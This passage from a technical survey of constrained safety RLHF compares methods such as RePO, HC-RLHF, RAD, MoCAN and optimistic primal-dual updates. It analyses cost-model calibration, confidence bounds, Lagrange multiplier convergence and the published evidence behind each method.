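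In each batch, RePO optimizes only reward on safe responses. For unsafe responses, it uses the same combined loss as Safe RLHF, with the factor 1/(1 + λ).

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, first for helpfulness and then for safety. For Alpaca-7B, they used the released Beaver-v1 as the Safe RLHF model. The cost model and the reward model scored responses to test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and GPT-4o judged safety on a different mixture of prompts:

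| Starting model | Method | Change in average reward | Average cost | Unsafe by cost model | Unsafe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 56.01% | 76.26% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 9.42% | 48.84% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 19.28% | 40.50% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 3.92% | 27.97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 58.41% | 78.02% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 23.26% | 54.09% |
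| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 46.27% | 75.05% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 8.54% | 31.40% |

The average cost reveals little about how costs vary across responses. For example, the Safe RLHF model built on Alpaca-7B has an average cost 12.5 below the threshold that Dai and colleagues trained it with, yet more than 9% of its responses have a positive cost. The other responses must therefore have an average cost below −13.8.

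GPT-4o's figure of nearly half needs more careful interpretation, because only about a fifth of the prompts GPT-4o judged came from PKU-SafeRLHF. On those, it rated 19% of the Safe RLHF model's responses unsafe, against 6% for RePO. The rest came from four collections that test for hateful text, malicious instructions, controversial topics and everyday physical hazards. On the physical hazards, which were the hardest, GPT-4o rated 78% of the Safe RLHF model's responses unsafe, and 51% of RePO's. One of these prompts asks for a reason to hold soda in the mouth for an hour to remove plaque.

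The cost model's figures are not independent evidence, because RePO trains the policy to avoid positive scores from that same model. A low share of positive scores therefore shows mainly that the training worked. GPT-4o's ratings are better evidence, and they also put RePO ahead of Safe RLHF on safety with both starting models. GPT-4o also compared pairs of responses to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, with instructions to put harmlessness first. RePO won 63% of these comparisons and lost 18% with Alpaca-7B, but the two methods tied with Llama-3.2-3B, each winning 42%.

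The rectified penalty was not the only difference between RePO and Safe RLHF, though Peng and colleagues treat their comparison as a test of the penalty alone. On Llama-3.2-3B, the policy's learning rate was 2.5 times as high for RePO as for Safe RLHF. RePO also scaled its reward objective, but not its cost objective, down to a twentieth, and the listed settings for Safe RLHF include no such scaling.

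The table also gives reason to doubt that RePO works mainly by preventing compensation. If it did, we would expect RePO to produce clearly fewer unsafe responses than Safe RLHF at the same average cost. But RePO on Llama-3.2-3B and Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B ended with almost the same average cost (−12.43 and −12.50) and a similar share of unsafe responses (8.54% and 9.42%). This is only a rough check because the starting models differ, but part of RePO's advantage may come from lowering the average cost.

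### Doubts about the cost model

RePO makes the cost model's zero more important, but *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that this zero is unreliable. It objects that the training loss gives too much weight to comparisons and that the cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning.

The objection about comparisons starts from a count. For k responses to a prompt there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs to compare, but only k safety labels. With many responses, the comparisons could outweigh the labels. Suppose that y₁ and y₂ are both safe, that annotators rank y₂ as the more harmful of the two, and that y₁ has a fixed cost of −0.9. With N comparisons and K labels, the part of the loss that depends on the cost of y₂ is

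−N log σ(C₂ + 0.9) − K log σ(−C₂)

The comparisons push C₂ up and the labels push it down. At the minimum, σ(C₂) = (N/K) × σ(−0.9 − C₂). Five responses give ten pairs, so Pandit and colleagues set N/K to 2. This puts C₂ at about 0.1, which is in the harmful range even though annotators labelled the response safe.

However, Safe RLHF uses a different loss, which includes the labels of both responses in every comparison, so a response's label counts as often as the response is compared. N/K is then 1, whatever the number of responses, and C₂ is −0.45, which counts as safe. The counterexample also assigns all ten pairs to y₂, although one response out of five appears in only four pairs. It also fixes the score of y₁ at −0.9, but a real cost model could lower that score, which would satisfy both the ranking and the label of y₁.

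A weaker version of the objection still holds. Whenever annotators rank one safe response as more harmful than another, the comparison pulls the first response's cost up towards zero. The cost may keep the correct sign, but its size changes, and this affects the average.

Pandit and colleagues also calculate the loss for a safe and an unsafe response that the cost model already scores correctly, at −0.916 and 2.609. They put the safe response where the formula expects the more harmful one, get a loss of 12.212, and conclude that Safe RLHF penalises good cost models. With the responses in the right order, the loss is about 0.44.

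The objection about keywords rests on examples and audits. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored that response 0.80, which counts as unsafe, and also gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical. If a cost model often scores such refusals as harmful, a higher multiplier will push the policy away from explaining why it declines.

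Pandit and colleagues trained a replacement on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe, without any comparisons. It outputs a probability between 0 and 1. They then took 1,000 prompts from their own test set and had human experts check the responses that each cost model called safe:

| Responses from | Cost model | Called safe | Confirmed by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Replacement | 786 | 714 |
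| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Replacement | 898 | 842 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 |

When either cost model labeled a response safe, the label was correct more than 90% of the time, but Safe RLHF's cost model labeled most of the safe responses unsafe. It did even worse on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 benign prompts that contain dangerous-looking words and 200 harmful prompts. On the Safe RLHF model's responses, Pandit and colleagues counted its labels as correct for 18 of the benign prompts and 14 of the harmful ones, compared with 225 and 187 for the replacement cost model. A cost model that labels almost everything unsafe, including refusals, would score low on both sets of prompts.

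They also retrained the replacement on the Safe RLHF training data and tested both models on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data. Safe RLHF's cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 57.8%. The replacement flagged 526 of the unsafe responses and 22 of the safe ones, for an accuracy of 97.0%.

These audits are hard to reconcile with other results. Dai and colleagues report at least 84.5% accuracy for the cost model in every round. Peng and colleagues found that the released first-round cost model rated 90.58% of Beaver-v1's responses to PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts as safe, so it does not flag almost every response as unsafe. The replacement's 97.0% is also surprisingly high, because annotators of the related BeaverTails dataset agreed on the safety label only 81.68% of the time.

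A misplaced zero point on the cost scale could explain the audit's results. A cost model that ranks responses well but scores all of them several points too high will flag every unsafe response and most safe ones, as happened here. The error could come from the cost model itself or from how the audit read its scores, and the published figures don't show which. Such an error would matter a great deal in training. In the example with two kinds of prompt, adding 6 to every cost makes a threshold of 0 as strict as −6 was before, and the model then refuses half of all benign requests.

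Pandit and colleagues do have evidence that the cost model affects the trained policy. They kept Safe RLHF's Lagrangian method and changed only the cost model. According to human evaluators, the share of safe responses rose from 64.0% to 75.3%, and the share that were both safe and helpful rose from 59.2% to 65.6%. The prompts came from their own collection, which favours a cost model trained on similar material. (Their full method also replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty.)

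Regardless of the audits, the replacement's 0-to-1 scale has the advantage that a very safe response can offset a harmful one only slightly. If complying with a harmful request is scored 1 and everything else 0, the average cost is the share of harmful responses, so a designer can state the limit as a rate.

### A margin for sampling error

Even with a perfect cost model, training measures the average cost on a sample of responses. The sample can meet the threshold when the true average does not. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It trains with a stricter constraint,

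average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

where τ is the threshold and K comes from Student's t-distribution, a standard tool for judging how far a sample average may lie from the true one. A multiplier enforces the constraint, as in Safe RLHF. The finished model then takes a safety test on prompts that training did not use. The test computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost,

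average cost + t × standard deviation / √m

where m is the number of test prompts and t depends on the chosen failure probability δ. If the bound exceeds τ, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the algorithm has at most a δ probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ. The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples. It also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the training data contains, which would no longer hold if they used new attacks.

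In a made-up case where costs have a standard deviation of 10, δ is 10% and there are 4,000 test prompts (the number used for HC-RLHF), the measured average cost must be about 0.2 below the threshold to pass the test. The margin during training is much larger, because it depends on the batch size and because Chittepu and colleagues multiply its two parts by 4 and 2. With batches of 128 responses it is about 5, so with a nominal threshold of 0 the model is trained towards an average cost of −5.

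In the main test of the guarantee, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 30 times with a threshold of 0 and a δ of 10%. All 30 models passed the safety test and met the threshold on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials would be about 4%, so the result supports the guarantee.

They also trained Llama-3.2-3B once with each method at each of five thresholds. Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. Single runs are weak evidence, and HC-RLHF would be expected to do better because it aims several points below its threshold.

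The same difficulty affects the comparisons of quality, because the two methods were in effect training towards different average costs. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o-mini preferred HC-RLHF's responses for harmlessness in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 29%, and for helpfulness in 55% and 30%. Running Safe RLHF with a threshold of about −5 would show how much the confidence bound adds.

HC-RLHF's guarantee does not prevent safety compensation, in which low-cost responses offset high-cost ones. If half of a model's responses score −12 and half score 6, the model easily passes the test at a threshold of 0, because its average is −3 and the margin is only about 0.2.

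Chittepu and colleagues trained the HC-RLHF cost model on harm rankings alone, leaving out the safety labels, which they say artificially inflate and deflate the costs. Safe RLHF uses those labels to set the zero point of its cost scale, and without them a cost of zero has no fixed meaning. The HC-RLHF guarantee therefore applies to a cost whose relation to actual harm is unclear, and a threshold of −4 in HC-RLHF cannot be compared with −3 in Safe RLHF.

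### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

A year later, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replaced the limit on the average with a comparison between two distributions of costs. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of the trained model's responses from lowest to highest, does the same for a reference model, and compares them position by position. Write Q(u) for the cost at position u, so that Q(0.5) is the median and Q(0.95) is exceeded by only 5% of responses. RAD requires

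average over u of max(Q_reference(u) − Q_trained(u), 0) ≥ κ

The trained model must therefore improve on the reference by a total of at least κ. A multiplier enforces this constraint too.

The aim is for the trained model to have lower costs at every position, a relation known as first-order stochastic dominance. The constraint does not guarantee this. Suppose that half of the reference model's responses cost −6 and half cost 6. If the trained model lowers the safe half to −26 and leaves the harmful half unchanged, costs fall by an average of 10 across all positions. The model then meets a κ of 10 without removing any harm. The constraint also ignores positions where the trained model is worse, so it is weaker than a requirement to lower the average cost by 10. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee needs the gaps at these positions to be zero, and say that the gaps typically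 shrink towards zero during training.

RAD can do more than limit the average cost when it weights the positions unequally. One option, conditional value at risk (CVaR), counts only the responses with the highest costs, so making the safe half safer in the same example would not affect the result. Other weightings count every position but give the worst ones more weight.

Chittepu and colleagues tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B with κ = 10. The reference model's average cost was close to 0, so they gave Safe RLHF a threshold of −10 to match. This is at least a stated reason for a threshold, though it says how far the model should improve and not how harmful it may remain. The training cost model also judged the results, and these are averages over three runs:

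| Method | Share of safe responses |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% |
| RAD, weight on a single position | 88% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% |
| RAD, three other increasing weights | 96% each |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, as the argument above suggests. Putting all the weight on one position gave worse and less consistent results. The CVaR version is the most informative because it produced more safe responses than Safe RLHF despite a higher average cost. Both methods used the same starting model, cost model and test prompts, so this is more direct evidence than the RePO comparison that the average is a poor target. The cost model's zero point is again uncertain, since the paper gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for that model.

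The gain was smaller with an outside judge and unfamiliar prompts. GPT-4o-mini compared responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, and judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of cases and more harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. These rates varied by about seven percentage points between runs, so the lead could be due to chance. Two of the weightings that emphasise the worst responses more gradually had clearer leads. One was less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.0% of cases and more harmful in 19.9%, and the other was less harmful in 30.4% and more harmful in 20.7%. The reward model also rated those two about as helpful as Safe RLHF, but rated the CVaR version less helpful.

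## What theory says about convergence and oscillation

Even with an accurate cost model and a sensible threshold, the method works only if the multiplier reaches the right value during training and the policy converges with it. When the policy may be any probability distribution and the objective includes a KL penalty, researchers can prove that the right multiplier exists, and developers can estimate it before training begins. Real runs are harder to analyse because the policy is a neural network and because the policy and the multiplier change together in small steps.

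### The best policy for a given multiplier

Fix λ and consider a single prompt. Let π₀ be the starting model, b the cost threshold and S(y) = r(y) − λ(c(y) − b) the combined score of a response y. The policy should maximise the average of S minus β KL(π, π₀). To find the best policy, define

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) exp(S(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(S/β) over the starting model's responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing out the KL divergence between any policy π and π_λ, and rearranging, gives

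(average of S under π) − β KL(π, π₀) = β ln Z − β KL(π, π_λ)

The term β ln Z does not depend on π. The other term is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the unique best policy. It reweights the starting model's probabilities so that if one response scores one point higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by exp(1/β).

In the previous section's example, complying with a harmful prompt has a reward of 4 and a cost of 8, and refusing has a reward of 0 and a cost of −8. If the starting model complies half the time, the best policy complies with probability σ((4 − 16λ)/β). Without a KL penalty, it would always comply for λ below 0.25 and always refuse for λ above 0.25, and at exactly 0.25 every mixture would be equally good. With a KL penalty at β = 1, compliance falls smoothly, from 69% at λ = 0.2 to 31% at λ = 0.3. A threshold of −4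 allows the model to comply a quarter of the time, and the best policy does so at λ ≈ 0.32. The KL penalty thus gives each λ a single best policy, whereas without it even the right multiplier may not single out a policy that meets the threshold.

### Reducing the problem to one number

Averaging β ln Z over all prompts gives the highest value that the Lagrangian can reach at each λ, which is the function g from the background section:

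g(λ) = average over prompts of β ln [average over π₀ of exp((r − λc)/β)] + λb

Its first two derivatives are

g′(λ) = b − C(π_λ)

g″(λ) = (1/β) × average over prompts of the variance of the cost under π_λ

A variance cannot be negative, so g is convex and raising λ never raises the average cost of the best policy. The function g reaches its minimum where the average cost equals the threshold, or at λ = 0 if the best policy there already meets the threshold.

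Strong duality also holds for this problem under Slater's condition. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which introduced SACPO, gives this result for a single constraint. Searching over every possible distribution of responses therefore reduces to finding one number, the Lagrange multiplier.

The second derivative also shows why the multiplier overshoots easily when the KL penalty is weak. In the example with a threshold of −4, the cost has a variance of 48 at the solution. Suppose training fully re-optimises the policy before every multiplier update and then adds α times the excess cost to λ. Near the solution, each update multiplies the error in λ by 1 − 48α/β, so the error shrinks only if α is below β/24. This limit is about 0.04 for β = 1 and 0.004 for β = 0.1.

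### Computing the multiplier before training

The formula for g involves only the starting model's responses, so evaluating it doesn't require training a policy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) used this to develop a two-stage method in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. They first sample responses from the starting model, score them for reward and cost, and find the λ that minimises g. They then train the language model once, with that λ as a fixed weight.

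Their constraint requires the trained model to have a lower average cost than the starting model by a chosen margin. This is equivalent to a threshold on the average cost, but the cost scale doesn't need a meaningful zero. If the cost model adds an arbitrary constant to the cost of every response to a given prompt, subtracting one model's average from the other's cancels the constant. The margin therefore also works with cost models trained only on rankings, but like RAD's κ, it doesn't specify an absolute level of harm.

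For the second stage, Huang and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs by supervised learning. DPO relies on the formula for π_λ, which implies that the difference between two responses' scores equals β times the difference between their log-probability ratios, log(π/π₀). In the version called MoCAN, Huang and colleagues sampled a preference label for each pair of responses from the Bradley-Terry probabilities implied by r − λc, then trained on those labels. Another version, PECAN, replaces the reward and cost models with two policies, one trained on helpfulness preferences and the other on safety preferences, and uses their log-probability ratios as scores.

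They tested MoCAN on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models released for Beaver-v1. From 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, they computed multipliers for eight margins, trained a model with each, and measured how much the average cost fell on test prompts:

| Multiplier | Predicted fall in average cost | Measured fall (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
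| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval, and in the other two cases the model was safer than predicted. The first row is negative because, with a small penalty, training for reward still made the model more harmful. Keeping the average cost at its starting level required a multiplier of about 0.35.

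These margins are modest. Using the released cost model on similar prompts, Peng and colleagues measured a fall of almost 19 points between Alpaca-7B and Beaver-v1. The formula may also be hard to use for much larger changes. With β = 0.1, a response that scores one point higher gets about 22,000 times the weight, so the estimate for each prompt depends almost entirely on the best one or two of the 128 samples, and it cannot describe a policy that finds responses better than any of them. The table is therefore good evidence that the trained models did about as well as picking the best of 128 responses, but weaker evidence that they reached the exact optimum. Huang and colleagues found that the computed multiplier is too high when there are fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, particularly for large margins. The number of prompts mattered less, and about 600 were enough for reasonably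 large margins.

They also prove that modest errors in the cost model cause only modest violations. Let ε be the typical error in the cost difference between two of the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The trained model misses its margin by at most a multiple of ε, and the multiple grows as the trained model moves away from the starting model. For example, the multiple is about 8 if training restricts the model, for each prompt, to a set of responses that made up 1% of the starting model's output and keeps their relative proportions unchanged.

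GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models with the starting model on separate safety and helpfulness prompts. By its judgements, the MoCAN models were safer at a given level of helpfulness than the alternatives, including the released Beaver-v1 and models trained with ordinary DPO. PECAN did slightly worse, probably because the log-probability ratios predicted human preferences less reliably than the reward and cost models did. Each model took about 15 hours to train on a single graphics card. Huang and colleagues estimated that Safe RLHF would take 40 to 60 hours, but they extrapolated that figure from another method. Dai and colleagues' actual rounds were shorter, though they ran on far more expensive equipment.

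If the estimate of λ is good enough, a developer can set an explicit limit on average cost and keep the multiplier fixed during training. An adaptive multiplier would then be useful when the starting model's samples are a poor guide to the final policy, such as when training must greatly reduce harm.

### The same calculation without training

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, from July 2026, minimises the same function but does not change the language model's parameters. Its method, LARA, samples responses to a small set of calibration prompts and finds λ by binary search, which works because the average cost never increases as λ increases. It then uses r − λc to choose among responses to users' questions. In best-of-N sampling, for example, the model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc.

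Best-of-N sampling differs from sampling from π_λ in that N, rather than β, determines how far the choice moves from the starting model. It met the threshold in the experiments, though the theory alone does not guarantee this. With Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, multipliers smaller than the computed one violated the threshold, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. For methods that steer each token as the model writes, the computed λ is only a heuristic.

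The paper bounds the error in λ from using a finite sample, but the bound is far too loose to be useful at a typical β. It contains the factor exp(2(R + ΛC)/β), where R and C are the largest possible reward and cost and Λ is the largest multiplier considered. If all three are 1 and β is 0.1, this factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

With Llama, best-of-N sampling at the computed multiplier of 0.6 gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of the training-free methods, according to the Beaver reward and cost models. Safe RLHF did better, both on these models' scores and in GPT-4o-mini's ratings. But GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-N responses hardly changed between multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o-mini not separating the two qualities, since its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. Another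 possible explanation is that the penalty mostly removed features that only models trained on this kind of data score as harmful.

### Why the policy and multiplier can circle the solution

Safe RLHF alternates between one small policy update at the current multiplier λ and an update to λ, rather than computing λ beforehand. Each update therefore responds to a value that is about to change. Suppose the average cost starts above the threshold while the multiplier is at its right value. The multiplier rises and pushes the cost down. By the time the cost reaches the threshold, the multiplier is well above its right value, so the cost keeps falling. The multiplier then declines, but the cost starts to rise only after the multiplier has dropped below its right value, and the cycle begins again.

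Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, demonstrate this with a bilinear problem, in which the objective is a product of the two players' variables. In one dimension, let x be the excess of the cost over the threshold and u the excess of the multiplier over its right value. With simultaneous steps of size η, the updates are

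x ← x − ηu

u ← u + ηx

The solution is x = u = 0. Each step rotates the point (x, u) around the origin and multiplies its distance from the origin by √(1 + η²). In the general version, η is multiplied by a singular value of the matrix that links the two players. With a step size of η = 0.1 and a singular value of 1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step and doubles in about 139 steps. A full turn takes 63 steps and increases the distance by 37%.

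This example leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the starting model and damps the motion. A simple illustration, not a model of any real run, adds such a pull:

L = −(β/2)x² − λx

where λ is again measured from its right value. The policy's update becomes x ← (1 − ηβ)x − ηλ. For β below 2, the point still rotates, but the squared growth factor per step is now 1 − ηβ + η². It spirals inwards if η is below β and outwards if η is above β. With β = 0.1, a step of 0.05 halves the distance in about 550 steps, while a step of 0.2 doubles it in about 70.

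Convergence also depends on the order of the updates. The illustration updates the policy and the multiplier at the same time, so the multiplier's update uses the old policy's cost. If it uses the new policy's cost, the squared growth factor is 1 − ηβ, which is always below one. At β = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the distance to the solution then shrinks by 1% a step instead of growing by 1%. Without damping, alternating updates circle the solution at a bounded distance. Safe RLHF updates the multiplier after the policy, as does Li and colleagues' general scheme for constrained RLHF, so their bilinear example makes convergence look worse than it is in the procedure it is meant to explain.

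Delay, such as that from Safe RLHF's moving average of the cost, brings the problem back. An average over the last ten updates is based on costs that are 4.5 updates old on average. For small steps, the condition for convergence in the illustration is approximately

delay × multiplier's step × κ² < β

where κ is the scale of the costs. The policy's own step drops out. At β = 0.1 and κ = 1, the multiplier's step must be below about 0.02 with this moving average. Doubling every cost cuts the largest safe step to a quarter. The condition also suggests a weakness in Safe RLHF's update rule, whose effective step is roughly αλ². A run that is stable at λ = 1 could start to spiral at λ = 5, where the step is 25 times as large. On the other hand, Safe RLHF's KL penalty grows relative to the reward as λ rises, which adds some damping. Only recorded multiplier curves can show how these effects balance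 in practice.

Training the policy to completion before each multiplier update also prevents circling if the multiplier's step is small enough. The updates then become gradient descent on the convex function g, and Huang and colleagues prove that this converges. But this method requires retraining a language model for every update.

### Average guarantees and last-iterate guarantees

Many convergence theorems for primal-dual training concern the average over a run, and the average can be close to the solution even when no single point is. In the bilinear example with a step of 0.1, the average of the first 63 points lies at only 6% of the starting distance from the solution, although the last point is 37% further away than the first. The high and low phases of the cycle cancel out. (With a fixed step this eventually fails, because the spiral keeps growing, so such theorems require a step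 that is small for the length of the run or limits on how far the variables can move.)

For a language model, the average over a run is a mixture of policies. To use it, a developer would have to keep every checkpoint and choose one at random for each response. Averaging the checkpoints' parameters produces a different model, to which the theorem does not apply.

A mixture can also meet the limit by averaging checkpoints that are too harmful with ones that are more cautious than necessary. If half of the checkpoints have an average cost of 4 and the other half −4, the mixture averages 0 and meets a threshold of 0. This is safety compensation between checkpoints instead of between responses. A developer who releases only the last checkpoint gets one kind of model or the other, depending on when the run stops.

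Li and colleagues therefore argue that constrained RLHF needs last-iterate guarantees, which apply to the final policy. The argument is sound, but developers can release an earlier checkpoint instead. Dai and colleagues chose among checkpoints by evaluating them, and a run that circles the solution at a moderate distance will repeatedly reach the right average cost. But at those moments the multiplier is usually far from its value at the solution, so the policy may be about to change quickly and may not be the most helpful one available at that cost.

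### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called the optimistic primal-dual method, in which the policy and the multiplier each respond to a forecast of the other. The algorithm keeps a current and a predicted version of both. Each round has four steps:

1. Predict the next policy by improving the current policy at the multiplier predicted in the last round.
2. Predict the next multiplier by adjusting the current multiplier for the average cost of the policy predicted in the last round.
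3. Go back to the current policy and improve it at the newly predicted multiplier.
4. Go back to the current multiplier and adjust it for the average cost of the newly predicted policy.

A charge for moving away from the current values keeps each step small.

A simpler version of the idea replaces g_t, the gradient used for the next update, with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. This adds the latest change in the gradient to the gradient, as if that change will continue. In the bilinear example with a step of 0.1, the distance then shrinks by about 0.5% a step instead of growing by 0.5%. When applied to a multiplier's update, the rule adds a term proportional to the current violation to the usual running total of violations. This makes it closely related to the PID controllers that other researchers use for damping.

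The theorem for the full algorithm assumes Slater's condition, bounded reward and cost scores, and a starting model that gives every response a probability of at least some positive number p_min. With suitable step sizes, Li and colleagues prove that

average KL(optimal policy, current policy) + (λ* − λ)² ≤ constant × ρ^(t−1)

where λ* is the optimal multiplier, t counts the rounds and ρ is below 1. The error in the current policy and multiplier thus has a bound that shrinks by a fixed factor each round, with no averaging. How useful this is depends on ρ. If ρ is 0.99, the bound halves every 69 rounds, but if ρ is 0.99999, halving takes about 69,000. The assumption about p_min is also far from harmless for text, because a response of 100 tokens that each have a probability of 0.1 has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

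The first example illustrating the optimistic method has two possible responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The policy may give the first response at most 30% of the time, which is also how often the starting model gives it. With β = 0.05 and steps of 0.6, the optimistic method converges and the standard method does not. The step size explains much of this difference. If the standard method uses the same kind of policy step and updates the policy and the multiplier simultaneously, small errors near the solution grow by about 2% per step at a step size of 0.6, but shrink at any step size below about 0.24. The standard method would also converge with steps of 0.6 if it updated the multiplier using the new policy's cost.

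In the larger experiment, Li and colleagues trained the reproduction of Alpaca-7B with the Beaver-v1 reward and cost models. The optimistic version satisfied the cost constraint while keeping a competitive reward, and the standard version ended with worse safety. In the final evaluation, the optimistic version scored better on average for both helpfulness and safety. However, Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes that would make the standard method unstable. The multiplier's learning rate was 0.5, 12.5 to 50 times the values in the Beaver runs. The experiment shows that optimistic updates tolerate a badly chosen learning rate better, but it does not show whether they improve on Safe RLHF at its published settings.

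The experiment also tests only part of what the theorem covers, because Li and colleagues applied the 2g_t − g_{t−1} rule only to the logarithm of the multiplier and trained the policy with ordinary PPO updates. For a single constraint with scores of up to 10 in absolute value, their example of a suitable setting would correspond to a multiplier step of about 0.03.

### What changes when the policy is a neural network

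A neural network may be unable to represent π_λ because its parameters affect many responses at once. The resulting loss is called the parametrisation gap, and it limits how far strong duality can fail.

Let P be the best value of the objective, including the KL penalty, that any distribution can reach within the threshold, and let P_net be the best value that the network can reach within it. For each λ, find the highest Lagrangian value that the network can reach, and let D_net be the lowest of these values over all λ. Then

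P_net ≤ D_net ≤ P

The left inequality is weak duality. The right one holds because, at every λ, the best value a network can reach is at most the best value over all distributions, and by strong duality the minimum of the latter over λ is P. The network's duality gap, D_net − P_net, is therefore at most P − P_net, the amount lost by restricting the policy to a network. If the network is flexible enough to come close to the ideal policy, the gap is almost zero, even though the problem is not convex in the network's parameters.

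The size of the loss depends on the multiplier. Suppose that the network can copy any distribution closely enough to match its objective to within ε_r and its average cost to within ε_c. To be sure of meeting the threshold b, it can copy the best distribution for the stricter threshold b − ε_c, provided that some distribution meets that one comfortably. Since the multiplier is the price of a stricter threshold,

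P − P_net ≤ ε_r + λ′ε_c

where λ′ is the optimal multiplier at the stricter threshold. With ε_r = 0.2, ε_c = 0.5 and λ′ = 2, the loss is at most 1.2 units of reward. The same network would lose up to 5.2 at λ′ = 10. Inexact control of the average cost thus does the most damage when the threshold is so strict that helpfulness is already expensive.

This argument is about the best possible network, which PPO may not find. A small duality gap also does not guarantee that the policy converges. If the policy could be any distribution, each λ would have exactly one best policy, but two quite different networks may be equally good at the optimal multiplier, one too harmful and the other too cautious. Training could then switch between them while the multiplier hardly changes.

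Li and colleagues extend their theorem to neural networks by allowing an error in every policy update. The current policy then approaches only a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size is up to 2/(1 − ρ) times the error term for a single update, or 200 times if ρ is 0.99. The result also assumes that each update stays close to an exact natural-gradient step, which measures distance by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than in its parameters. PPO's clipping has a similar purpose, but clipped updates don't necessarily satisfy this assumption.

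The theorems also assume a constant KL weight, whereas in Safe RLHF it changes with λ. Suppose a run settles with a positive multiplier, an average cost exactly at the threshold, and the best policy for that multiplier. That policy solves the standard problem with the KL weight implied by the final multiplier, a weight the developer did not choose directly. The convergence proofs do not cover the path to this solution, because the KL weight changes along the way.

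## What training runs show about the multiplier

In theory, a multiplier may settle, oscillate around the right value, or grow without bound if no policy can meet the limit. Dai and colleagues published one multiplier curve, which plots λ in the first round of Safe RLHF alongside a moving average of the cost. They take it as a sign that the method balances itself. They say the multiplier was smaller once the model met the limit, which kept training from over-optimising for harmlessness.

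A falling multiplier shows that the model met the cost limit, but it is weak evidence that λ found the right value, because the update rule lowers λ whenever the measured average cost is below the threshold. Better evidence would be a λ that levels off above zero while the average cost stays at the threshold, or several runs that start from different values of λ and end at the same one. The first round probably did not end in such a balance. Peng and colleagues measured an average cost of −12.50 for the released Beaver-v1 on their test prompts, and the threshold was 0. If the training prompts gave a similar average, the model was far safer than the limit required and λ was still falling when the round ended.

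A moving average also hides quick swings in cost, and a single run can't show variation between runs. Rounds two and three would be better places to look for oscillation, because they combined a stricter threshold with a multiplier learning rate four times as high. The published curve covers only round one. Dai and colleagues say that Safe RLHF tended to maintain harmlessness in the third round instead of increasing it, and they credit the multiplier. But the prompts, preference models and starting model had also changed by then, so the multiplier is only one possible cause.

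### A capped multiplier in Safe RLHF-V

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, applied the method to models that take images as well as text. They found that ordinary multiplier updates could make the model collapse, so they added a cap, which they call a budget bound:

λ ← λ + α(J_C − b), kept between 0 and ν_max

Here J_C is the average cost, b the threshold and ν_max the cap. (The paper's appendix repeats Safe RLHF's rule for ln λ, with no cap, which leaves some doubt about the rule that the code followed.)

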